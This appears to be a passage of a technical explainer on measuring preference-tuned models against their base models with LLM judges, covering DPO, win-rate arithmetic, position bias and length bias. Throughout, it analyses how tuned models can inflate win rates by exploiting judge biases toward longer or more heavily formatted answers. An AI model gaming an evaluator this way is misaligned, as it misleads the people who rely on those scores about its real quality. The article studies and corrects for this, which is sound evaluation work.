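# Do Preference-Tuned Models Still Beat Their Base Models When the LLM Judge's Biases Are Controlled?

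## What is a win rate against a base model, and what would it mean for one to survive?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It usually comes last, after pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. To show that the tuning worked, developers often compare the tuned model with its base model, which here means the model just before preference tuning, whether it had only been pretrained or had already learned to follow instructions. Having people compare the answers is slow and expensive, so another language model, called the LLM judge, often does it instead. The main result is a win rate, roughly the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tuned model's answer.

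An LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order, length and formatting of the two answers as well as their quality, and on whether the judge is related to one of the models. A win rate of 60% may therefore mean that the tuned model is better, that its answers have acquired features the judge favours regardless of quality, or both.

### How preference tuning works

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers, and human annotators or another language model choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

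A simpler method is now common. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by an exponential function of the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this formula expresses the reward through the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which for a single pair of answers is

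$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over all pairs in the dataset. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The quantity $s(y)$ is the log-probability of $y$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ comes from the RLHF penalty and controls how closely the tuned model stays to the reference. If training starts from the reference model, $s$ is initially zero for both answers, so every pair has a loss of log 2,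 about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. The pairs that the model orders most wrongly affect the weights most.

Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference in the loss whenever they have one, so the reference is usually the same base model that the tuned model is later compared against. A low loss does not guarantee a win in that comparison, so developers have to measure the win rate separately. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that the loss is computed on a fixed set of stored answers, and a model can rank those better while its own output shifts towards answers that people like less.

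### From prompts to a percentage

A direct win rate sets the tuned model against its own base model. The calculation runs as follows.

1. The evaluator chooses a set of prompts, preferably ones that played no part in training.
2. Both models answer every prompt.
3. The evaluator puts each prompt and its two answers into a judge prompt, a template that labels the answers by position and tells the judge what to look for.
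4. The judge names the better answer or declares a tie. Some set-ups use a graded rating instead, or the probability that the judge assigns to each choice.
5. The evaluator counts 1 for each win of the tuned model, ½ for each tie and 0 for each loss, and takes the average.

Suppose the tuned model wins on 440 of 805 prompts, ties on 86 and loses on 279. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (440 + 43) / 805, or 60%. Excluding ties, it is 440 / 719, or 61.2%, so a reported win rate should include the rule for ties.

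Zhang and Ranganath generally define a win rate as the expected probability that one model's answer beats another's, averaged over the prompts and the answers each model tends to write. They also prove that, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, this is the only way of scoring a model that respects both the preferences in the data and how often each prompt and answer occurs. The proof gives win rates a firmer basis than most evaluation metrics have, but it applies to whatever source of preferences the evaluator chooses. If an LLM judge replaces human raters, the same formula gives a win rate under the judge's preferences instead of theirs.

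In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compared several tuned models with their instruction-tuned starting points on 805 prompts. They averaged the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, after a statistical correction for answer length. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the best DPO version had a win rate of 64.5%, and the best version trained with their own method, MMPO, had 63.4%. But for the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, the best DPO version had a win rate of only 16.3%, so it did much worse than its starting model.

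On a benchmark, the tuned model and the base model each face the same fixed third model, and the gain is the tuned model's win rate minus the base model's. This makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, but the same ten-point gain can imply different direct win rates, meaning how often the tuned model beats the base model head to head. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly at the level of whole models, a rise from 45% to 55% against the third model would imply a direct win rate of about 60%, whereas a rise from 5% to 15% would imply about 77%. Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

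### Three common benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 contains 805 instructions chosen to resemble what users typed into an early public chatbot demo. GPT-4 Turbo is both the fixed opponent and the judge. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer, with the order of the answers randomised. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added the length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the latest official version of the public leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024 and covers no frontier model released in 2026. Researchers still use the prompts, as Najafi and Fyshe do in their comparison. EvalScope's toolkit also offers the benchmark, but its *alpaca eval* page lists only the raw win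 rate.

Arena-Hard grew out of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rate 200,000 of those questions for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, then kept 500 demanding ones. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, a 2023 version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It sees each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A second version of Arena-Hard followed in spring 2025. It has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

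MT-Bench is older and smaller. It was introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. In its most scalable form, GPT-4 marks each answer out of ten and the score is the average over all 160 turns, so the gain from tuning is measured in points rather than as a win rate. The judge can also compare two models' answers side by side, which does give a win rate. MT-Bench no longer distinguishes strong models well. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Li and colleagues found that it separated only 22.6% of pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. The last figure comes from Arena-Hard's own developers, but one would expect a benchmark with as few questions as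 MT-Bench to separate models poorly.

### Sampling error

Any set of prompts is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. If each prompt yields a win or a loss independently of the others, the 95% confidence interval around a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a win rate of 60% the formula gives the following.

| Prompts | Margin of error | 95% interval |
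|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 500 | ±4.3 points | 55.7% to 64.3% |
| 805 | ±3.4 points | 56.6% to 63.4% |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 points | 58.0% to 62.0% |

A 60% win rate is clearly distinguishable from an even split on 805 prompts, but only barely on 100. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 2,400 prompts. Ties narrow the confidence interval slightly, to ±3.2 points in the worked example above.

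Judging each pair in both orders does not double the sample, because both verdicts concern the same two answers. Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgments still rest on 500 prompts. A benchmark gain is also more uncertain than either of the win rates it is calculated from. Two win rates near 25% on 805 prompts each have a margin of about ±3.0 points, while the margin on their difference is about ±4.2 points if the errors are independent. But both models answer the same prompts against the same opponent, so their errors tend to be correlated, and comparing them prompt by prompt gives a narrower interval.

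These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were sampled, not for variation between training runs or for bias. If a judge's bias toward long answers adds five points to a win rate, an estimate from ten thousand prompts will be very precise but still five points too high.

### Why tuning may exploit a judge's biases

Five biases matter most in comparisons of this kind.

- Position bias: the judge tends to prefer an answer because of the slot in which it appears.
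- Length bias, also called verbosity bias: the judge tends to prefer the longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing.
- Style bias: the judge tends to prefer certain formatting or a certain tone when the content is the same.
- Self-preference: the judge tends to rate its own answers, or those of its model family, above their quality.
- Preference leakage: the judge tends to favour a model that learned from data or labels produced by the judge or a related model.

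Position bias differs from the judge's other biases because a model cannot learn to put its answer first. It depends on how the evaluator orders the answers, and it distorts the result most obviously if the tuned model's answer always comes first. The other biases respond to features of the answers themselves, and preference tuning changes those features. The DPO loss uses which answer an annotator preferred, but not the reason. If the preferred answers in the dataset are longer, use more bullet points or sound more confident, training makes the model's answers longer, more heavily bulleted and more confident, along with any improvement in content that the pairs teach. A judge with the same preferences as the annotators then rewards those features again when it compares the answers.

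Zheng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MT-Bench score, which an LLM judge assigns, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Much of the MT-Bench gain was surely real, because a model fresh from pretraining can improve a lot just by learning to answer the question. The AlpacaEval leaderboard gives a more direct reason to be suspicious of preference tuning. When Dubois and colleagues controlled for length, the biggest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through RLHF.

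A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. GPT-4 scored the answers in one of the two preference datasets Najafi and Fyshe used, and one of their two judges was a smaller model from GPT-4's developer. The other judge came from a different company, so averaging the two would reduce any bias towards the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly, but would not remove it.

### Three ways for a win to survive

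Researchers may say that a result "holds" after they correct for bias by swapping the order of the answers, adjusting for length or changing the judge. "Holds" can mean three different things.

The weakest claim is that the win rate stays above 50%, or that a benchmark gain stays above zero. To allow for sampling error, the whole confidence interval should lie above that threshold. A stronger claim is that the margin stays the same size. A direct win rate that drops from 64% to 55% is still a win, but it has lost more than half of its margin over 50%. A third claim is that the ranking of tuning methods stays the same, for instance that DPO still beats a rival trained on the same data.

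None of these determines the others. If a correction lowers method A's win rate from 66% to 54% and method B's from 62% to 57%, both still beat the base model, but both have lost much of their margin and their order has reversed. Correcting a bias that inflated every method's win rate equally would shrink all the margins without changing the ranking. A correction can also raise a win rate, as adjusting for length may do when the tuned model writes shorter responses than its base model.

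Which claim matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to release the tuned model or keep the old one mainly needs the first. Someone weighing the gain against the cost of tuning, or against a loss of ability elsewhere, needs the second. A paper that proposes a new method needs the third, but the differences between methods are often too small to support it. Najafi and Fyshe's best DPO and MMPO results on the 8-billion-parameter model differ by 1.1 points, which is well inside the usual sampling error for 805 prompts, so the ranking of the two methods would be uncertain even if the judges were unbiased.

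### Human preference as the yardstick

Calling a verdict biased requires a standard to compare it with. Researchers usually use human choices, because open-ended prompts have no answer key and preference tuning aims to produce answers that people prefer. By that standard, LLM judges do fairly well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons in which both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Including ties and order-dependent verdicts lowered the figures to 66% and 63%. For whole models, Dubois and colleagues report that controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

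Those averages overstate the judge's reliability for this comparison. Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An instruction-tuned base model and its preference-tuned successor will often be nearly evenly matched. People also disagree about close pairs. In a study by Rafailov and colleagues, human raters comparing summaries from two competing tuning methods agreed with each other only 65% of the time. A high rank correlation across dozens of models of very different strength is therefore weak evidence that the judge can rank one close pair correctly.

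Human preference is also flawed. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may respond to surface features rather than to things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. Arena, the organisation behind the site, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by votes. Human choices can also change. When Zheng and colleagues showed their experts GPT-4's reasoning in cases where the two disagreed, the experts called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice in 34% of cases.

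A judge's "bias" can mean a departure from what people prefer or from what makes an answer good. If people share the judge's taste for something that doesn't make an answer better, the judge is biased only in the second sense. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncontrolled because the human raters in their data also liked longer answers. They began controlling for it after the leaderboard showed that models could exploit the judge's taste in ways that probably would not have worked on people. If users do like somewhat longer answers, a full correction for length removes part of what they like along with the judge's excess preference for length, so the corrected win rate may understate how often those users would choose the tuned model.

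## How much can the order of the two answers change the win rate, and what does swapping it correct?

Position bias is the easiest of the five biases to remove from a win rate, because evaluators can reverse the order of the answers. But they can combine the verdicts from the two orders in several ways, which can give very different win rates.

### One set of verdicts, six figures

Suppose a judge compares answers from a tuned model and its base model on 100 prompts. It sees each pair once in each order and must pick a winner each time. The tuned answer wins in both orders on 45 prompts and loses in both on 25. On the other 30, the verdict changes with the order. The judge picks whichever answer comes first on 25 of these prompts and whichever comes second on 5.

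| Method | Calculation | Tuned model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned answer always first | 45 + 25 | 70% |
| Tuned answer always second | 45 + 5 | 50% |
| Average of the two orders | (70 + 50) / 2 | 60% |
| Consistent-verdict rule, ties counting half | 45 + 30 / 2 | 60% |
| Strict wins (both orders) | 45 | 45% |
| Wins among consistent verdicts | 45 / 70 | 64% |

With the same answers and the same judge, someone who ran only one order would find either a large win or no win, depending on which order they ran.

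Averaging the two orders and applying the consistent-verdict rule must give the same win rate here. If the tuned answer scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in each order, a prompt it wins twice averages 1, a prompt it loses twice averages 0, and a prompt on which the verdict flips averages ½, whichever slot the judge favoured. The consistent-verdict rule assigns the same scores. The two methods can differ only if the judge may declare ties. When the tuned answer wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it ¾ and the rule gives it ½. The effect is usually small. If the tuned answer wins once and ties once on ten prompts in a hundred, and the base answer does so on two, averaging gives a win rate 2 points higher than the rule does.

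The tuned model's strict win rate of 45% is below half but still higher than the base model's 25%. Strict win rates have no fixed break-even point, so they need to be compared with each other rather than with 50%.

Counting only consistent verdicts has the opposite problem. It drops the prompts on which the judge changed its choice when the answers were swapped, which widens the margin over 50%, in this case from 10 points to 14. If a judge flipped on 94 of 100 prompts and preferred the tuned model on 5 of the other 6, this method would report 83%, while averaging would report 52%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour particular model families, warns that some judges in a panel flip far more than others, so keeping only consistent verdicts also changes how much each judge counts.

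### How much judges differ

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used three metrics to test 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software-development benchmark. The tests included over 150,000 judgments in all.

- Repetition stability: the judge sees the same pair in the same order several times, and the metric is the share of trials that give its most common verdict, averaged over pairs.
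- Position consistency: the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders. In the example above it is 70%.
- Preference fairness: the direction of the lean, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to 1 for a judge that always picks the second. A judge whose flips go equally both ways scores 0.

The formula for preference fairness looks more complicated than it is. Let $P$ be the number of flips towards the first slot, $R$ the number towards the second and $n$ the number of pairs. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of all flips, subtract, and rescale so that the extremes are −1 and 1. If the judge must always pick a winner, this gives

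$$\text{PF} = \frac{1}{n}\left(R\cdot\frac{R}{P+R} - P\cdot\frac{P}{P+R}\right) = \frac{R-P}{n}$$

because $R^2 - P^2 = (R-P)(R+P)$. In the example it is (5 − 25) / 100, or −0.20. With its sign reversed, this number is also the gap between the tuned model's win rate in the first slot and its win rate in the second, 70% minus 50%. Always showing the tuned answer first therefore inflates its win rate by half the gap, or 10 points.

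The following results from Shi and colleagues show how far judges differ, and how far one judge can differ between tasks.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
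| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

When the two answers were swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs, but these changes favored the first and second slots almost equally, so a fixed order would hardly have changed its average verdict. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge on DevBench, however, moving a model's answers from the first slot to the second would have raised its win rate by about 75 points. Llama 4 Scout, an additional judge in the study, did nearly as well as GPT-4 on MT-Bench but picked the second slot almost every time on DevBench. A judge's good record on chat answers is therefore not evidence that it will be reliable on a different task.

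Random variation explains only a small part of this. Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and GPT-4 had 0.97 on both benchmarks, so repeating a question in the same order changed the verdict much less often than reversing the order did. High position consistency does not make a judge accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

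Shi and colleagues also found that the judge, the task and the gap in quality between the two answers predicted flips, while the length of the answers explained very little. The finding about quality is the most relevant to preference tuning, but it results partly from how they measured the gap. They defined it as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, counting flips as ties. Every flip pulls the win rate towards 50%, so a comparison with many flips will show a small gap even if the answers differ a lot in quality.

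Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino avoid that problem in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) by controlling the difficulty directly. They gave five models questions with one right and one wrong answer, in both orders. When the prompt included the passage containing the answer, position bias was nearly absent. It grew steeply as they made the choice more doubtful, first by removing the passage and then by replacing both options with irrelevant ones. These models were answering questions rather than judging essays or chat replies, but the result supports the idea that an answer's position matters most when the content gives the judge little basis for choosing.

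A tuned model and its base model are often nearly evenly matched, so swapping their answers should change a judge's verdict more often than it did in the MT-Bench results above. For those results, Shi and colleagues compared 30 models with Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, and many of the pairs were very unequal.

### What averaging does to the margin

Averaging the two orders cancels a judge's lean, but it usually doesn't give the win rate that an unbiased judge would have reported. A simple model shows why. Statisticians have long added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting LLM judges, traces back to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Let $d$ be the log-odds that the judge would prefer the tuned answer if it had no position bias, and let the first slot add a constant $b$ to the log-odds of whichever answer occupies it.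 The tuned model's win rates in the two slots are then

$$p_{\text{first}} = \sigma(d+b), \qquad p_{\text{second}} = \sigma(d-b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. Their average exceeds 50% by

$$\frac{p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{second}}}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\sinh d}{2\,(\cosh d + \cosh b)}$$

In this formula, the hyperbolic sine, $\sinh d$, has the same sign as $d$, so the average always falls on the correct side of 50%. The hyperbolic cosine, $\cosh b$, equals 1 when there is no bias and grows as the bias gets stronger in either direction, so any bias shrinks the margin.

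With $d = 0.5$, an unbiased judge would give the tuned model a 62.2% win rate. If $b = 1$, the tuned model wins 81.8% of the time in the first slot and 37.8% in the second, for an average of 59.8%. The average still picks the right winner, but its margin over 50% is a fifth smaller. The margin shrinks because the bias turns some pairs that the judge would otherwise have decided on content into flips, which give each model half a win. The tuned model would have won more of those pairs than the base model, so it loses more.

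Real biases can be much stronger than this, and they can favour the second slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position term for each of three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. The table uses these terms as values of $b$ to show what each judge would report for the same tuned model, with $d = 0.5$.

| Judge | $b$ | Tuned first | Tuned second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
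| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 59.6% | 64.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.57 | 48.3% | 74.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 13.6% | 94.5% | 54.1% |

The raw counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 are just as lopsided. Of 908 order-dependent results, it picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also the two judges in Najafi and Fyshe's comparison described earlier. If Haiku favored the second slot as strongly when judging chat answers as it did with these summaries, averaging the two orders would leave only about a third of the margin that an unbiased judge would find.

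An evaluator can undo the shrinkage, at least approximately, by averaging the log-odds of the two win rates instead of the win rates themselves. In the 100-prompt example, the log-odds of 70% and 50% are 0.85 and 0. Their mean is 0.42, which converts back to a win rate of 60.4%. The ordinary average was 60%, so the shrinkage was negligible. The adjustment matters only when the judge is strongly biased, and it is exact only if the same $d$ and $b$ apply to every prompt.

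Under these assumptions, the win rate averaged over both orders is good evidence that the tuned model still wins. It also preserves the ranking of tuning methods if the same bias applies to all of them, because it always rises with $d$. It is a less reliable measure of the gain's size.

Averaging the two orders can also favour one model if the first slot helps its answers more than the other's. Suppose the slot adds 1.2 to the log-odds of a tuned answer but only 0.6 to those of a base answer. If the two models were equally good, the tuned model's average win rate would be 56.1%. Length is an obvious possible cause of such a difference, since tuned answers are often longer, but Shi and colleagues found only a weak link between answer length and position bias, which suggests that any effect from length is small.

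### Random ordering

AlpacaEval shows the judge each pair once, in a random order. In the 100-prompt example, each of the 30 prompts whose verdict depends on the order has an even chance of counting as a win, so the expected win rate is again 60%. Random ordering removes the average effect of position bias with half as many judge calls as judging each pair in both orders.

The main disadvantage is that flips can't be detected. A judge that never flips and a judge that flips on a third of the pairs can both produce a 60% win rate, although averaging has shrunk the margin only for the second. The result also depends more on chance, since on these same 100 prompts the random choice of order alone could move the win rate by about 5.4 points in either direction.

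Judging each pair in both orders removes that source of chance, which narrows the 95% confidence interval from ±9.6 points to ±8.0. But if more prompts are available, using the same 200 judge calls on 200 different prompts, with the answers in random order, gives ±6.8. At the same overall win rate, swapping would use judge calls more efficiently only if the judge flipped on nearly half the pairs. A sensible compromise for a large evaluation is to randomise the order throughout and swap a subset, which is enough to estimate the flip rate. A fixed benchmark such as Arena-Hard has no extra prompts, so judging every pair in both orders makes more sense.

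Finding flips normally requires running the judge on both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) examines a possible shortcut, in which a simple classifier uses the judge's internal activations from one run to predict whether the verdict would change in the other order. Companies don't usually give access to these activations for their commercial models. The paper also points out that a flip does not show that either order is less accurate. If one answer is better, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, but the flip does not show which.

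### Why the 2026 results disagree

Of two sets of results published in 2026, one seems to show that position bias has almost disappeared and the other that it is severe. In *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with a different paper by Shi and colleagues, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers. For every judge, the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second was at most 0.04.

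In April 2026, Lech Mazur (@LechMazur, 2026) released a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story. Averaged over judges, the version shown first won 63% of the time. Among pairs for which it named a winner in both orders, the median judge chose a different version after the swap 45% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so most often, at 66%. According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the published data, the benchmark covers 27 judges and 193 story pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the two versions in response to the same editing request.

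A flip rate includes flips in both directions, while Soumik's score measures only the net lean. Leaving ties aside, choosing the first slot 63% of the time corresponds to 0.26 on his scale. This narrows the conflict, but 0.26 is still far above 0.04.

Some of Mazur's flips may also be noise. *Who Judges Matters* gives a limit on how often noise alone can cause a flip. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, its verdict flips with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above 50%. GPT-5.4 flipped more often than that, so noise alone can't explain its result. The median judge did not, but the first slot got 63% of the wins, and noise alone would give it 50%.

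Judges in both studies could declare a tie, so the tie option does not explain the difference by itself. But the option matters more when the two answers are identical, because a tie is then plainly correct. A judge with $b = 1$ would pick the first of two identical answers 73% of the time if it had to choose, yet it could score zero on Soumik's test by declaring a tie whenever the texts match. Abstaining can also matter in Mazur's results, where Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but named a winner in both orders on only 55% of the pairs.

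Closeness alone does not explain the bias either, since identical answers produced the least of it. The results fit better if judges rely on position when two answers differ visibly but neither is clearly better. Soumik's data on ordinary answers are consistent with this. When he ran 400 MT-Bench comparisons in both orders and counted disagreements as ties, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of them. The flip rate was lower, because some of these were pairs the judge had called a tie in both orders. He still concludes that a judge that favors neither position overall can be sensitive to position.

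The order effect probably depends on the task as well. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where judges compare answers that contain advertising, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges whose estimated order effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both test conditions. A small net effect can hide flips in both directions, but this result still contrasts sharply with the same model's strong preference for the first of two stories. The direction can change too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the first answer won most of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, while on the summaries in *BayesJudge* the same model leaned towards the second one.

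Soumik suggests that better instruction tuning has made position bias negligible since the earlier studies. Results from the newer judges in Mazur's benchmark make that hard to accept as a general claim. A direct test would give the same judges three kinds of answer pairs (identical, lightly edited and ordinary), with and without a tie option.

Identical answers are a poor guide to how much order matters when comparing a tuned model with its base model, since the two usually word their answers differently. Mazur's pairs probably overstate the flip rate, because two versions of one story are more alike than most pairs of independently written answers. *Ingest* likewise warns against applying the 45% figure to answers that differ in substance. Measuring the flip rate on the actual comparison is safer than borrowing either number.

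### Judges trained to compare answers

Some developers train a judge to choose between answers and use its choices to tune other models. Position bias in such a judge can affect the training data as well as the evaluation.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these judges on pairs with a known better answer. Each benchmark was run in its original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random order for each pair. The paper's own system, Rubric-ARM, first writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then judges the two answers against it. The table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether the judge can tell which answer followed the instructions, and the spread between the best and worst of the three orders, averaged over six benchmarks.

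| Judge | One fixed order | Reverse order | Random order | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B looks like a fairly good judge when the answers are in one order, but does much worse than chance in the other. Randomising the order removes this distortion, but the remaining accuracy is 51%, which is about chance. If such a judge compared a tuned model with its base model, the win rate averaged over both orders would be near 50% however much better the tuned model was. A result near 50% is therefore weak evidence that tuning failed, unless the evaluator also reports how often the judge changed its verdict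 when the answers were swapped.

Xu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability partly to random ordering during its training, which is plausible because a judge trained this way can't earn rewards by learning which position usually holds the better answer. But the judges in the table also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random ordering. When Xu and colleagues use Rubric-ARM to label pairs for DPO, they keep only the pairs for which the verdict is the same in both orders. For reinforcement learning, they average the two verdicts, so an answer that wins in only one order earns half the reward.

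## How much of the gain comes from longer and more heavily formatted answers?

Swapping the order of two answers does not remove length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing the tuned answer are the sum of a content effect $q$, a length effect $\ell$ and a position effect $b$. The total is $q + \ell + b$ when the tuned answer comes first and $q + \ell - b$ when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels $b$ but leaves $\ell$. Swapping also fails to remove bias toward bold text, bullet points and emojis, so a tuned model could win in both orders on every prompt just by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers.

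Correcting for these biases requires data on how the answers differ. In six comparisons from 2026, described below, 38% to 83% of the gain from DPO remained after correcting for length.

### How preference tuning changes length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm then common in RLHF, to tune 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged each tuned model against its supervised fine-tuned base model on 500 prompts.

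| | WebGPT (long-form questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Win rate of the PPO model over its base | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Share of the reward gain left at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight base answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

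The third row is based on the reward model's scores, not the judge's verdicts. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the improvement came from answers getting longer.

In the length-only experiment, the reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with a real reward model. But the last row of the table shows that length alone did not determine the judge's choices. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight base answers gave an average of 141 tokens and no gain, while the length-only model won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the base model discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers,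 which would mean that some of the extra length was useful.

DPO can lengthen answers far more than its training data would suggest. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tested it on dialogue and summaries in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary data. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a possible cause in the loss. The log-probability ratio $s(y)$ is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with answer length. It correlates only weakly with length on the training pairs, but substantially on answers the tuned model writes.

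Park and colleagues added $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the expression inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A training pair then affects the weights less when its preferred answer is longer and more when it is shorter. With this change, strongly tuned models wrote answers no longer than those of lightly tuned DPO models, but their win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The higher win rates evidently came from improvements other than extra length.

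Tuning can also shorten answers if the labels favour brevity. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the LLM that labelled the training data chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed. DPO on 240 pairs reduced the median answer to 75 characters, and the researchers rejected the model. Using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters did not solve the problem, because the colloquial style that the labels rewarded tends to be brief. A judge biased toward long answers would understate such a model's improvement.

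### The length-controlled win rate

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term each for the model, the length of its answers and the prompt. In simplified notation, the probability that the evaluated model wins on prompt $x$ is

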